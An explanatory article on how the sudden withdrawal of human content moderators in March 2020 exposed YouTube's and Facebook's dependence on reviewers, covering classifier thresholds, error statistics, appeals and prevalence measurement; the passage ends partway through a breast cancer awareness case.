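# What sudden losses of human reviewers reveal about automated systems' dependence on them

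## What human reviewers do in an automated system, and what their absence can show

Many systems that appear automated depend on human reviewers, who check, decide or correct individual cases. Social media companies use them to moderate content, and similar arrangements exist in fraud detection, financial trading, call centres and driverless taxi fleets. While the reviewers are working, an observer sees only the combined results of machine and people. If the reviewers leave suddenly, as many content moderators did in March 2020, a machine-only period begins, in which the machine makes decisions that people would normally check. The change in errors during this period gives some indication of what the reviewers had been doing.

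### One post, from score to label

Suppose someone posts a photograph with a slur in the caption. A classifier, a model trained to sort content into categories, gives the post a hate speech score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means more confidence that the post breaks the rule. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a separate system that takes this prediction and then deletes the post, demotes it or sends it to a person. Similarly, *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) reports that the social network Bluesky uses a commercial classifier to score images for 128 classes of content and a rule engine to apply fixed cut-offs to 16 of them.

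A cut-off of this sort is called a threshold, the score above which the machine acts on a case or sends it to a person. The Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA) gives an example with two thresholds, in which the machine removes anything that scores over 0.99 and queues anything between 0.8 and 0.99 for human review. If the post with the slur scores 0.9, the machine sends it to a person, which is called an escalation.

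The post is now in a queue, which Meta (2024) orders by how much harm a post could do, how fast people are sharing it and how likely it is to break the rules. The reviewer has to work out who is speaking, because members of a group sometimes use a slur about themselves as a form of self-empowerment, an example that Meta's *How review teams work* (2024) also uses. If the reviewer gets this wrong and removes the post, its author can appeal and a second reviewer can restore it. The decisions then go back to the classifier as training examples.

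### What the reviewers contribute

The reviewers' most visible job is to screen out false alarms. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) reports that each quarter its reviewers clear millions of videos that its machines flagged. Even a model's highest scores can be unreliable. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) examined the 0.5% of tweets that a model ranked as most hateful in each language and country. On average across languages, 38% of them were merely offensive, meaning they contained profane or aggressive language but did not target a protected group.

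Reviewers also judge cases that the machine cannot. According to Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* (2022), the technology finds repeated violations and obviously graphic material, while people make better decisions when it is unclear how the rules apply. This division of work changes over time. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (March 2026) reports that newer AI systems caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as people did, with over 60% fewer mistakes.

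People have continued to handle appeals for longer. TSPA argues that appeals and quality checks exist to scrutinise other decisions, so automating them makes serious problems more likely to go unnoticed. Under Meta's 2026 arrangements, a person still makes the final decision on a disabled account.

Reviewers also do the less visible work of supplying labels and measurements. In the traditional pipeline, people label examples according to a written policy and engineers train a classifier on the result. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) contrasts this with giving the policy directly to a large language model, which needs no labelled training set. This reduces the need for labels but does not end it. The system in *Case as Judge* (2026) also requires no training, but it starts from cases that human moderators have labelled. A random 10% of the labels in each round go through double-blind review, and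 moderators later audit samples of the system's logged decisions. People also label the samples from which a platform estimates prevalence, the share of content views that go to rule-breaking content. In *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), who all work at Meta, describe human effort in moderation as having moved from deciding cases to measuring decisions.

Reviewers also absorb surges, but only up to their capacity. A hundred moderators who each check 50 posts an hour for eight hours can check 40,000 posts. If users publish 10 million posts that day, the moderators see 0.4% of them, or 0.2% if volume doubles. A team with some slack can work through a backlog later or concentrate on the worst cases. Otherwise, it has to leave some cases unreviewed.

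Finally, people can stop a system that is working badly. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) mention that they once ran a model to report toxic comments on a Reddit forum, and that the moderators asked them to shut it down because it raised too many false alarms.

An error count won't capture everything that reviewers do. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine reasons why a regulator might want a person involved in automated decisions. They include correcting errors and keeping the system safe in an emergency, but also giving reasons for a decision, protecting the dignity of the person it affects, and slowing the process down. The last three could suffer during a machine-only period even if the error rate stayed flat.

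### Counting the errors

A false positive is an action on a case that the system should have left alone, such as removing an innocent post. A false negative is a failure to act on a case that needed action. Precision is the share of removals that were right, and recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the system removed. Raising one usually lowers the other, because a system set to catch more rule-breaking posts also catches more innocent ones.

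The table applies the two thresholds in TSPA's example to 10,000 hypothetical posts, 500 of which break the rules. 200 posts score above 0.99, and 2 of them break no rules. Another 200 score between 0.8 and 0.99, and 20 of them break no rules. The other 9,600 stay up, including 122 that break the rules. For simplicity, the reviewers make no mistakes.

| What happens between 0.8 and 0.99 | Rightly removed | False positives | False negatives | Rightly left up | Precision | Recall |
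|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers decide | 378 | 2 | 122 | 9,498 | 99.5% | 75.6% |
| No reviewers, machine removes everything | 378 | 22 | 122 | 9,478 | 94.5% | 75.6% |
| No reviewers, machine leaves everything up | 198 | 2 | 302 | 9,498 | 99.0% | 39.6% |

The same loss of staff produces quite different errors depending on the fallback mode, which is what the system does with a case when no reviewer is available. When the machine removes the whole middle band, wrongful removals rise elevenfold but precision falls by only five percentage points, so a company that published precision alone could make the loss look minor.

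Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, give the general form. Let *p* be the probability that a post breaks the rules, and assume that the classifier estimates it accurately. Removing the post automatically adds 1 − *p* expected false positives, leaving it up adds *p* expected false negatives, and sending it to a perfect reviewer adds no errors. Losing the reviewer therefore adds at least the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p* expected errors per post, which is 0.1 when *p* is 0.9 and 0.5 when *p* is 0.5. An organisation that gives its reviewers only the hardest cases can thus expect the largest increase in errors per reviewed case when they leave.

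Both assumptions are generous. Classifiers give unreliable estimates of their own accuracy, and reviewers make mistakes, as in the case of the slur. The value of reviewers is their net correction, which is the number of machine errors they fix minus the number of correct decisions they spoil. A machine-only period might reveal the standalone error rate, which is the error rate the machine would have if nobody corrected it.

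### Why a sudden withdrawal is informative

An organisation that chooses to remove reviewers normally starts where the machine already does well. Meta's stated rule in 2026 was to move to AI-first enforcement only after the technology had consistently beaten the existing systems in tests. If errors barely change after a step like that, it is weak evidence about reviewers who handle harder material. By contrast, the timing of a pandemic or a failed budget has nothing to do with the system's errors, so it can remove reviewers from cases where the machine was weak as well as those where it was strong.

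Researchers call this a natural experiment. An outside event changes one condition for some cases and not others, which lets them estimate an effect without a planned trial. *Using natural experiments to evaluate population health and health system interventions* (Craig, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) explicitly includes the withdrawal of a service. *Natural Experiments* (Craig, Katikireddi and colleagues, 2017), an overview, describes a case that closely resembles the loss of reviewers. In 2003 Oregon failed to agree on a budget and laid off more than a third of its traffic police. Two economists compared road deaths and injuries there with those in two neighbouring states, before and after the layoffs, and allowed for the weather and the number of young drivers. They estimated that the loss of policing raised deaths by 12–14%. The estimate is credible because the layoffs resulted from the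 budget failure rather than from safer roads.

That study uses difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in an unaffected group from the change in the affected group over the same period. Suppose wrongful removals rise from 2 to 5 per thousand posts in a language that lost its reviewers, and from 2 to 3 per thousand in a language that kept them. The estimated effect of the loss is (5 − 2) − (3 − 2), or 2 per thousand.

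The subtraction works only under certain assumptions, and *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) names two as central. The first is parallel trends, which means that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the event. The second is no anticipation, which means that nobody changed their behaviour beforehand because they expected the event. A sudden event makes the second assumption more plausible, but not the first.

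### Four tests for any episode

*Was there an unaffected comparison group?* A worldwide event makes one hard to find, because every country and platform may lose reviewers in the same week. Sometimes a partial substitute exists, such as a type of content the machine had always handled alone. Without any comparison, a rise in errors could be part of an existing trend.

If an effect appears when reviewers leave and reverses when they return, their absence is more likely to have caused it. Clinical researchers use the same logic when they start a treatment, stop it and watch whether the patient goes back to the earlier state. *Single-Case Experimental Designs to Evaluate Novel Technology-Based Health Interventions* gives the example of a stop-smoking programme that begins just as cigarette prices rise. A simple before-and-after comparison cannot separate the two causes, but ending the programme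 while prices stay high may do so. With reviewers the test is weaker than it looks, because engineers may have changed the system in the meantime by retraining the classifier or moving its thresholds.

Other changes at the same time can make the effect of losing reviewers hard to isolate. Marc Faddoul, in Brookings' *COVID-19 is triggering a massive experiment in algorithmic content moderation*, called the 2020 withdrawal of moderators a "forced experiment", but pointed out that it coincided with record user traffic and a wave of misinformation about the virus. Error rates per post can correct for the extra traffic, but not for a change in what people were posting. If the organisation also lowers its removal threshold on the day the reviewers leave, the figures show the combined effect of the absence and the new threshold.

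The easiest test to overlook is asking who counted the errors, because reviewers produce many of the error statistics. The reversal rate, for example, is the share of appealed or re-examined decisions that reviewers overturn. If nobody hears appeals, the platform records no reversals, even if the machine has wrongly removed many posts.

Agarwal and colleagues use such records to set a minimum for the number of wrongful removals. Each successful appeal is a removal that the platform itself has conceded was wrong, so the minimum holds whoever chose to appeal. In their example, a platform that has promised an error rate of no more than 3% makes a million removals and reverses 47,000 of them. Its error rate is therefore at least 4.7%, and the finding that it missed its target would stand unless more than 36.2% of the reversals were themselves unjustified. A low count of reversals would not show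 that errors are rare, since it may just mean that few people appealed or that the platform granted few appeals. Appeal reviewers are also not independent judges, because they work from the same rulebook and training as the system under examination. If they share the system's misreading of a policy, the resulting errors would not appear in the count.

### People leave, demand outruns them, or the machine fails

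Three kinds of event can look alike from outside because each produces a burst of bad automated decisions. In the first, reviewers leave and the system keeps running. In the second, reviewers stay, but demand grows so fast that most cases no longer reach them. The first two both reduce the amount of human checking per case, so both are evidence of how much the system depended on it.

The remaining possibility is that the machine itself breaks. In March 2021 Twitter suspended users for up to 12 hours for posting the word "Memphis", which TSPA attributes to a bug. The extra errors in such a case measure the size of the fault and don't show what reviewers had been catching before it. Machine failures can, however, show whether people notice them. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, used a glitch in a risk-scoring tool for child-maltreatment hotlines to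 study whether staff were more likely to change the tool's decision when its score was wrong. The staff were working throughout, so the glitch could not show what happens without them.

The clearest case of reviewers leaving came in March 2020, when YouTube and Facebook sent many of their moderators home. This also affected the people who heard appeals and labelled samples for error statistics. That month the New York Stock Exchange closed its trading floor and continued electronically. In Michigan, the state unemployment agency's MIDAS system charged people with benefit fraud without a caseworker. Call centres and robotaxi fleets provide the cases in which requests for human help exceeded the staff available. Between 2016 and 2026, several companies also deliberately replaced moderators or editors with software. Those cases need the most caution because the companies chose when to do it.

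## Wrongful removals and missed harm on YouTube and Facebook in 2020

Before the pandemic, more than 30,000 people reviewed posts and videos for the largest social networks, according to a POLITICO article that the Hungarian government (2020) reposted. Many of them worked for outside contractors. On 12 March, The Intercept (2020) reported that Facebook workers hired through the consulting firm Accenture were still at their desks and had received contradictory instructions about sick pay. Four days later, YouTube and Facebook announced that they would operate with far fewer reviewers.

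### Why the work did not go home with the reviewers

YouTube announced that its automated systems would begin removing some videos without human review, and that some of these videos might not break its rules. To limit the damage, it would issue strikes, which are penalties against a channel, only when it was highly confident of a violation. It also expected appeals to take longer. A later log by YouTube (2021) dates the announcement to 17:00 UTC on 16 March.

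Facebook (now Meta) followed that evening. In a running log of its pandemic measures, Facebook (2020) said it would send all its contract content reviewers home over the course of the week. It did not expect the change to affect users "in any noticeable way", though it allowed for slower responses and more mistakes. By 19 March, it expected more mistakes, warned that it would never get to some user reports, and said it probably would not review disputed removals again.

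On a press call on 18 March, Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, explained why reviewers could not simply work from home (Facebook, 2020). The biggest reason was that some material, such as posts about suicide, is distressing to view for long periods. The offices provided mental health support and required breaks, which Facebook could not enforce in someone's home. Some queues also exposed private data, and because other firms employed the reviewers, Facebook first had to negotiate new arrangements with those firms. Google's *Actions to reduce the need for people to come into our offices* similarly reports that Google, YouTube's parent company, kept some staff on site because they needed access to the most sensitive content and account data.

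Facebook, at least, never relied on automation alone during this period. Full-time employees took over the queues for suicide, child exploitation and terrorism, and Zuckerberg said he was assigning more people to suicide and self-injury content than before. In late April the company began planning a voluntary return to the office for a small number of reviewers. By 12 May most contract reviewers could work from home, according to the transcript of a second call that Facebook (2020) published.

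POLITICO reported that Facebook still kept the most explicit material away from remote reviewers. Guy Rosen, the company's vice president of integrity, said in August that graphic content is very hard for reviewers to moderate at home "with people around them", as quoted in SBS's *Facebook takes down seven million posts for sharing false coronavirus information*. Reviewer capacity therefore came back sooner for some kinds of content than for others, which matters for the category figures below.

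### YouTube chooses to remove more

With few reviewers left, YouTube chose to let its automated systems remove more videos without human review, knowing that some of those videos would not break its rules. The other option it saw was to use automation less and act only on what the remaining reviewers could check, which would have kept accuracy high but left more harmful videos up.

The wider net was risky because the classifiers, Google said, were deliberately configured to pick out content that *may* break the rules. That setting makes sense when a person reviews each video before any action is taken, but much less sense when the system acts on the classifier's guess without review.

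Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 videos in a day. Of these, 400 score above 0.9, and 360 of those break the rules. Another 300 score between 0.7 and 0.9, and 210 of those break the rules. The other 300 score between 0.5 and 0.7, and 120 of those break the rules. Reviewers normally check all 1,000 and, for simplicity, make no mistakes. Now there are only enough reviewers to check 200. Assume that if they check the 200 highest-scoring videos, they find that 180 break the rules.

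| What the company does | Innocent videos removed | Harmful videos left up |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers check all 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Reviewers check the top 200, the rest stay up | 0 | 510 |
| Machine removes everything above 0.9 | 40 | 330 |
| Machine removes everything above 0.7 | 130 | 120 |
| Machine removes everything above 0.5 | 310 | 0 |

Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other, and no setting recovers the results in the first row. The best setting depends on how bad each error is. Let *p* again be the probability of a violation, and suppose that leaving up a harmful video is *k* times as bad as removing an innocent one. Removing a video then has an expected harm of 1 − *p*, and leaving it up has an expected harm of *kp*, so removal is better when *p* is greater than 1/(1 + *k*). If the two errors are equally bad, the company should remove a video only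 when it is more likely than not to break the rules. If a miss is nine times as bad, the company should remove any video with more than a 10% chance of being harmful, even though most videos near that threshold will be innocent.

YouTube followed this pattern, accepting lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety in particular. It reported that removals of content its systems suspected in those areas more than tripled. TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* reports that removals for violent extremism rose from about 260,000 to 921,000, while those for child safety doubled. The tripling is therefore clear for extremism but doubtful for child safety as a whole.

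More removals do not necessarily mean that YouTube caught more abuse. The Cato Institute suggests that the extra child-safety removals may include clips of family gatherings by a pool, and YouTube mentioned dares and other innocently posted videos. Wrongful removals can also do more than annoy uploaders. POLITICO reported that scores of Syrian activists, who use social media to document possible war crimes, lost their accounts overnight, often with no right to appeal.

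### What 161,000 reinstated videos prove

The second quarter of 2020 was the first full quarter under the new arrangements. The appeal and reinstatement counts below come from The Independent's *YouTube removes record number of videos as human moderators replaced by AI* (2020), and the removal counts come from Tubefilter (2020). The last three rows are calculated from these figures.

| YouTube videos | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
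|---|---|---|
| Removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Reinstated after appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Appeals as a share of removals | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Reversal rate on appeal | 25% | 50% |
| Reinstatements as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

YouTube wrote that it had removed "more than double" the previous quarter's number of videos, but the count rose from 6.1 million to 11.4 million, which is 1.87 times as many. Rounding cannot explain the gap.

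The first quarter of 2020 was also an unusually low starting point, with removals about two million below normal (WARC, 2020), which accounts for a good part of the apparent near-doubling. The second-quarter total was still a record, but it was only 27% higher than the 8,988,500 videos YouTube removed in the second quarter of 2019 (Neowin, 2020).

As in the example from Agarwal and colleagues, the number of reinstatements is a minimum for the number of mistakes. Here that minimum is about 161,000 videos, or 1.4% of the total. Some of those videos may have been removed in the previous quarter, because appeals take time, but this would not change the figure much.

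The 50% reversal rate covers only removals that were appealed, so it doesn't justify an estimate of 5.7 million mistakes among all 11.4 million removals. More than 97% of removals drew no appeal, and people who appeal are presumably more likely than others to have a good case. The appeals alone show only that between 1.4% and 98.6% of all removals were wrong, because reviewers confirmed just 164,000 removals as correct. The top of that range is absurd given what else is known about the classifiers, but the appeals data can't rule it out.

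Owners of wrongly removed videos also had reasons not to appeal. An uploader who received no strike had less to gain by appealing. Many uploaders may not have cared about the video, since 42% of removed videos had no views and another 24% had between one and ten, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation*.

The change between the quarters is more informative than the figures for either one. People appealed about the same share of removals, but the reversal rate doubled. If the same sorts of people were appealing as before, YouTube's removals had become much less accurate. YouTube made 5.3 million more removals than in the previous quarter and 120,000 more reinstatements. If 6.1 million of the removals, the previous quarter's total, were as accurate as before, at least 2.3% of the extra removals were wrong, more than three times the previous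 quarter's minimum error rate.

The doubling of the reversal rate may partly reflect a change in who appealed. Uploaders with hopeless cases might normally appeal to try to remove a strike. When YouTube stopped issuing most strikes for unreviewed removals, some of them may have stopped appealing, which would raise the reversal rate even if accuracy stayed the same. This probably doesn't explain the whole doubling, because YouTube says it accepted less accurate decisions. But the numbers alone aren't enough to separate the two effects, or to separate the loss of reviewers from YouTube's simultaneous decision to remove videos more readily. If YouTube had removed videos less readily instead, the same loss of staff might have led to fewer wrongful removals than usual and an unknown number of harmful videos left up.

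### Facebook and Instagram went in both directions

Facebook publishes how many pieces of content it acted on in each category. An action can be a removal, a warning screen or a disabled account. The table gives these counts in millions, as Facebook first published them. They come from Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report August 2020* (2020) and two later summaries by Rosen, *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* and *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Fourth Quarter 2020*. A dash marks a quarter that the summaries left out.

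| Category | Q4 2019 | Q1 2020 | Q2 2020 | Q3 2020 | Q4 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, Instagram | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.275 | 1.3 | 3.4 |
| Self-harm, Facebook | 5.0 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Child exploitation, Instagram | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | – |
| Child exploitation, Facebook | 13.3 | 8.6 | 9.5 | 12.4 | – |
| Hate speech, Instagram | 0.8 | 0.8 | 3.3 | 6.5 | 6.6 |
| Hate speech, Facebook | 5.7 | 9.6 | 22.5 | 22.1 | 26.9 |
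| Terrorism, Facebook | 7.5 | 6.3 | 8.7 | – | – |
| Bullying, Facebook | 2.8 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 6.3 |

Instagram acted on 79% less self-harm content in the first full quarter after the reviewers left, and on roughly half as much child exploitation content. Rosen (2020), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*, attributed both declines to having fewer reviewers. He attributed the increases in action against hate speech and terrorism content to better technology.

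How Facebook finds each kind of content helps explain the difference. Facebook can remove hate speech automatically when a classifier's score is high enough, without a reviewer looking at each new post. During the first half of 2020, engineers expanded this automation in Spanish, Arabic, Indonesian and Burmese and improved it in English.

Moderation of self-harm content is harder to automate because the same words or images can break the rules in one post and be allowed in another. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report Suicide and Self-Injury*, Facebook bans posts that encourage self-injury but allows people to discuss it and seek support. An automated system that removed every mention would also remove posts from people asking for help.

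Reviewers had a second role in self-harm and child exploitation, which may have magnified the effect of their absence. Facebook relies heavily on matching software, which compares new uploads with a database of known violations and removes identical or nearly identical copies. According to Rosen, reviewers help to improve this software. If people upload a new image another 500 times after a reviewer confirms it, the software can catch all 500 copies, but it may miss every one if no one has confirmed the image. This would explain how losing a limited number of decisions could produce such a large fall in actions, although Facebook did not publish figures showing how much of the fall happened this way.

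The disruption did not follow the pattern Zuckerberg had expected. On the March call, he told reporters to look up the proactive rate, the share of the content acted on that Facebook's systems found before any user reported it. He expected less disruption where the rate was high. On Instagram, the rate for self-harm was almost 90% in the first quarter, but actions then fell sharply, while the rate for hate speech was 45% and actions quadrupled. For bullying on Facebook, the rate was 16% at the start of 2020, according to Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Q4 2021* (2021), and actions stayed level.

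The proactive rate failed as a guide because it measures who found a post first, not who decided what to do with it. Rosen said on the May call that when the software finds a post, its confidence is sometimes too low to remove it, so a person decides. A category can thus have a proactive rate of 90% and still depend on people for many of its removals. The order in which reviewers returned probably mattered too. Rosen attributed the increase in bullying actions partly to the return of some reviewers, but the most graphic material had to wait for people who could work in an office.

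Staffing does not easily explain why actions on child exploitation halved on Instagram but rose by about 10% on Facebook. Rosen had said in May that the two apps shared their detection and review systems and a central team. He also said that the company built some systems for Facebook first, so one guess is that Facebook's matching was more mature and depended less on new human decisions.

### How much of the fall was due to missing reviewers

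Facebook's own count of actions on self-harm content is the weakest evidence in the table. Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020) reports that the count fell from 5 million in the last quarter of 2019 to 1.7 million in the first quarter of 2020, and then to 911,000. Reviewers began to leave on 16 March, when 16 days of the first quarter remained. If Facebook had acted at a steady rate until that day and then stopped entirely, the first-quarter count would have fallen by less than a fifth, but it fell by two-thirds.

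About four-fifths of the decline between late 2019 and mid-2020 had therefore happened by the end of March, and most of it must have had another cause. The 5 million may have been a peak, since the count for the third quarter of 2019 was 2.5 million. Rosen warned in May that these numbers fluctuate a lot because a few viral posts can push them up for one quarter.

Instagram's self-harm count is much better evidence, because it dropped sharply after the reviewers left and recovered after they began to return. Using the first-quarter figure of 1.3 million as a baseline slightly exaggerates the drop. Rosen (2020), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, May 2020 Edition*, attributed a 40% increase in that quarter to improved matching of text and images. Measured from the previous quarter's 0.9 million, the count still fell by 69%.

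The recovery is harder to attribute to reviewers than the fall. Actions reached 3.4 million in the last quarter of 2020, more than two and a half times the level before the reviewers left. Rosen credited "increased reviewer capacity", but he also wrote that the company was still only slowly regaining its review workforce. A smaller workforce than before is unlikely to have produced so many more actions by itself. Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* (2024) reports that the company had meanwhile widened its policy to cover more types of graphic self-harm content, which explains part of the increase.

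The same log shows a more serious problem with reading the fall as missed harm. In the second quarter of 2020, Facebook had acted on some posts as violent and graphic content when they belonged under self-harm. It discovered this after regaining some manual review capacity in early September, and later moved posts from one category to the other on both Facebook and Instagram. The automated system had detected these posts but classified them under the wrong rule. The log does not give the number of posts, so it is unclear how much of Instagram's 79% fall would remain after the correction. The episode shows that reviewers had also been putting removals in the right category.

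Facebook's jump to 22.5 million hate speech actions is poor evidence of what the loss of reviewers did, though the loss may have encouraged Facebook to automate more. Actions had already risen by 70% between the last quarter of 2019 and the first quarter of 2020, according to Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report Infographic* (2020), and Rosen said that better detection was the main reason. The jump continued a trend that began before the reviewers left, and it did not reverse as they came back. It is even harder to say how many of the extra actions were mistakes, because Facebook had largely suspended appeals.

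Finally, a count of actions can fall because the system is missing more harm or because people are posting less. Prevalence, which is based on views, would help tell these apart, but Facebook could not calculate it for several categories that quarter. For self-harm, it published only an upper limit of 0.05% of views, which would have been the same even if the true figure had tripled from 0.01% to 0.03%.

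The two measures can move in opposite directions. Between the third and fourth quarters of 2020, Facebook's actions against hate speech rose by more than a fifth, while the prevalence of hate speech fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. Rosen attributed the fall mainly to changes in how Facebook ranked posts in people's feeds, which reduced how many people saw hateful posts whether or not Facebook removed them.

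Counts from outside the companies are rare. POLITICO reported that French campaigners against racism and antisemitism found over 40% more hate speech on Twitter during this period and said that Twitter had removed less than 12% of it. This is direct evidence that harmful posts stayed up, but without a removal rate from before the pandemic, it cannot show that enforcement had become worse.

### Two faults that could pass for a staffing problem

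On 17 March, the day after Facebook's announcement, Facebook and Instagram users found that legitimate posts, including news articles about the virus, had disappeared. They saw a notice that the posts were spam. Gizmodo reported that Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, suggested this might be the start of machine learning "going nuts with less human oversight". His explanation was plausible and seemed to fit the timing.

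Rosen blamed the removals on a bug in a spam filter and said they had nothing to do with staffing changes among the moderators, according to NDTV. Software that removes links to abusive websites had also removed many other posts. The Japan Times (2020) reported that Facebook had restored all of those posts, whatever their topic.

The timing gives Rosen's account some support. Facebook had said only the evening before that it would send reviewers home over the course of the week, so many of them were probably still working, and Zuckerberg expected the shortage of human decisions to degrade the trained systems only over the long term. But most of the evidence is the company's own word. Sophos pointed out that a spokesperson did not say what had caused the fault or how Facebook had fixed it. If Rosen was right, a software fault removed the posts that vanished that day, and counting them among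 the effects of losing reviewers would overstate those effects.

Facebook's actions on child exploitation dropped in the fourth quarter of 2020, which could easily have looked like the result of another shortage of reviewers. On a press call in February 2021, Rosen gave two other reasons. In mid-November, engineers had introduced an error into the matching systems, which let through content that the company later had to remove. The third-quarter count had also been unusually high because of a burst of viral posts. Rosen did not say which app the burst affected. If it was Instagram, those posts account for some of the recovery there from 0.5 million to 1.0 million, and returning reviewers account for less of it.

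## How losing reviewers also stopped appeals and error measurement

Facebook could still publish how much content it acted on in the spring of 2020, because software can count removals by itself. Mistakes are harder to count because someone first has to judge that a decision was wrong, and Facebook relied on its reviewers for that too. When they went home, it lost much of its ability to measure how well its automated systems worked without them.

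### How a wrongful removal becomes a known mistake

Suppose one of Meta's classifiers wrongly removes a photograph. The owner is notified and appeals, which adds one to the count of appealed content. A reviewer checks the photograph against the written rules, finds no violation and restores it, which adds one to the count of restored content. The restored count also includes posts that Meta restores for other reasons, as New America's *Digging into Facebook’s Fourth Community Standards Enforcement Report* explains. The reviewer's decision also becomes a training label, because Meta uses every reviewer decision to train its technology.

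If any of these steps fails, the mistake stays out of the statistics. Leaving aside appeals that reviewers grant by mistake, the expected number of posts restored after an appeal is

*N* × *e* × *a* × *h* × *g*

where *N* is the number of removals, *e* is the share that are wrong, *a* is the share of wrongly removed posts whose owners appeal, *h* is the share of those appeals that a reviewer hears, and *g* is the share of those in which the reviewer recognises the mistake. With a million removals, 5% of them wrong, 10% of the wrong ones appealed, every appeal heard and 80% of mistakes recognised, the platform restores 4,000 posts. If the error rate then doubles to 10% but nobody hears appeals, it restores none.

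### How a platform estimates what it missed

Appeals mainly reveal wrongful removals. To estimate how much harmful content it has missed, a platform can measure prevalence. Facebook (2019) explains that it samples content views and labels whether each one shows a violation of its rules. If 50 of 100,000 sampled views do, prevalence is 0.05%. A post viewed a million times is a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post viewed once. The sample can also include violations that nobody detected or reported, which a count of removals omits.

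The labelling requires particular knowledge. For hate speech, Facebook sends samples to reviewers across different languages and regions, according to its *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* (2020). Changes in how reviewers work can also affect the measured prevalence. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) shows that the measured prevalence of adult nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta attributed the apparent increase to better reviewer training and new review workflows, which affected how people labelled the samples.

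A classifier's scores cannot replace these labels on their own. *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks* (Torabi, Arora and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that Facebook used to combine scores with human labels. It estimates the share of posts, rather than views, that break a rule. The software divides posts into bands by score, and people label a sample from each band. Prevalence is the sum of *w* × *p* over all bands, where *w* is the share of posts in a band and *p* is the estimated share of that band that breaks the rule.

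For example, suppose 99% of posts fall in a low-scoring band where 0.01% break the rule, and 1% fall in a high-scoring band where 4% do. Prevalence is 0.99 × 0.01% + 0.01 × 4%, or about 0.05%. If the reviewers leave, the machine can still work out the share of posts in each band (*w*), but nobody is checking whether the share of each band that breaks the rule (*p*) has changed.

Estimating how often rare violations occur takes many labels. Torabi and colleagues report that Facebook collected roughly 1,000 new labels a day for each group of policies, and that on many days none of the labelled posts broke the rule. They therefore pooled up to 30 days of labels and reported an upper limit on the violation rate. If a simple random sample of 30,000 posts contains no violations, the 97.5% upper limit is about 0.012%. If the sample has only 3,000 posts, the limit rises to about 0.12%, which is higher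 than the 0.05% upper limit that Facebook published for self-harm. A large enough loss of labels can therefore make the estimate useless even if some labelling continues.

### What Facebook stopped counting in 2020

For the second quarter of 2020, Facebook published no prevalence figure for violent and graphic content or for adult nudity. Rosen said the company had prioritized removing harmful content over "measuring certain efforts". Gizmodo reported that Facebook's actions on violent and graphic content fell from 25.4 million to 15.1 million that quarter. Prioritizing removal was a reasonable use of scarce reviewers, but it left this large drop unexplained.

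Facebook also largely stopped hearing appeals, as it had warned in March. Users could still say they disagreed with a removal, and Rosen later said the company had reviewed many of these complaints and restored some posts. The digital rights group EFF found that Instagram recorded no appeals in the second quarter and Facebook very few. The table gives the counts EFF took from Facebook's August 2020 report, with a dash where EFF gave no figure.

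| Policy and app | Appealed, Q1 | Appealed, Q2 | Restored, Q1 | Restored, Q2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism, Instagram | 8,100 | 0 | 690 | 70 |
| Child nudity and exploitation, Instagram | – | 0 | 16,200 (after appeal) | 10 |
| Terrorism, Facebook | 180,100 | Almost none | 199,200 | 533,000 |

On Instagram, removals for child nudity and exploitation roughly halved, while restorations fell from 16,200 to 10. If Instagram had restored the same share of removals as in the first quarter, it would have put back about 7,800 posts. Most likely, thousands of wrongly removed posts stayed down. The removals that continued may have been somewhat more accurate, for instance if more of them were copies of images that reviewers had already confirmed, but it is hard to believe that the error rate fell by a factor of several hundred in the same weeks that appeals stopped.

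YouTube kept its appeals open, and its reversal rate doubled. Instagram had stopped considering appeals, so comparing the two companies by restored posts alone could wrongly suggest that Instagram's automation had worked better.

For terrorism content on Facebook, by contrast, restorations rose from about 3% of removals to about 6%, even though almost nobody could appeal. EFF attributed the difference between the two apps to the availability of appeals on Facebook, but its own figures show that Facebook restored the 533,000 posts without any appeal from users. Facebook may have corrected many copies of the same mistake at once. If matching software removes thousands of copies of a harmless video, Facebook can restore them all after finding the error once. In that case, the rise would be little evidence of how often the system made separate mistakes. The restorations do show that a platform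 can find some errors without appeals, but not that it finds most of them.

### The breast cancer awareness case

In October 2020 a user in Brazil posted an image to Instagram for Pink October, a breast cancer awareness campaign. It contained eight photographs of symptoms, five of which showed uncovered female nipples. A nudity classifier removed the post, although Facebook's rules expressly allowed nudity for this purpose.

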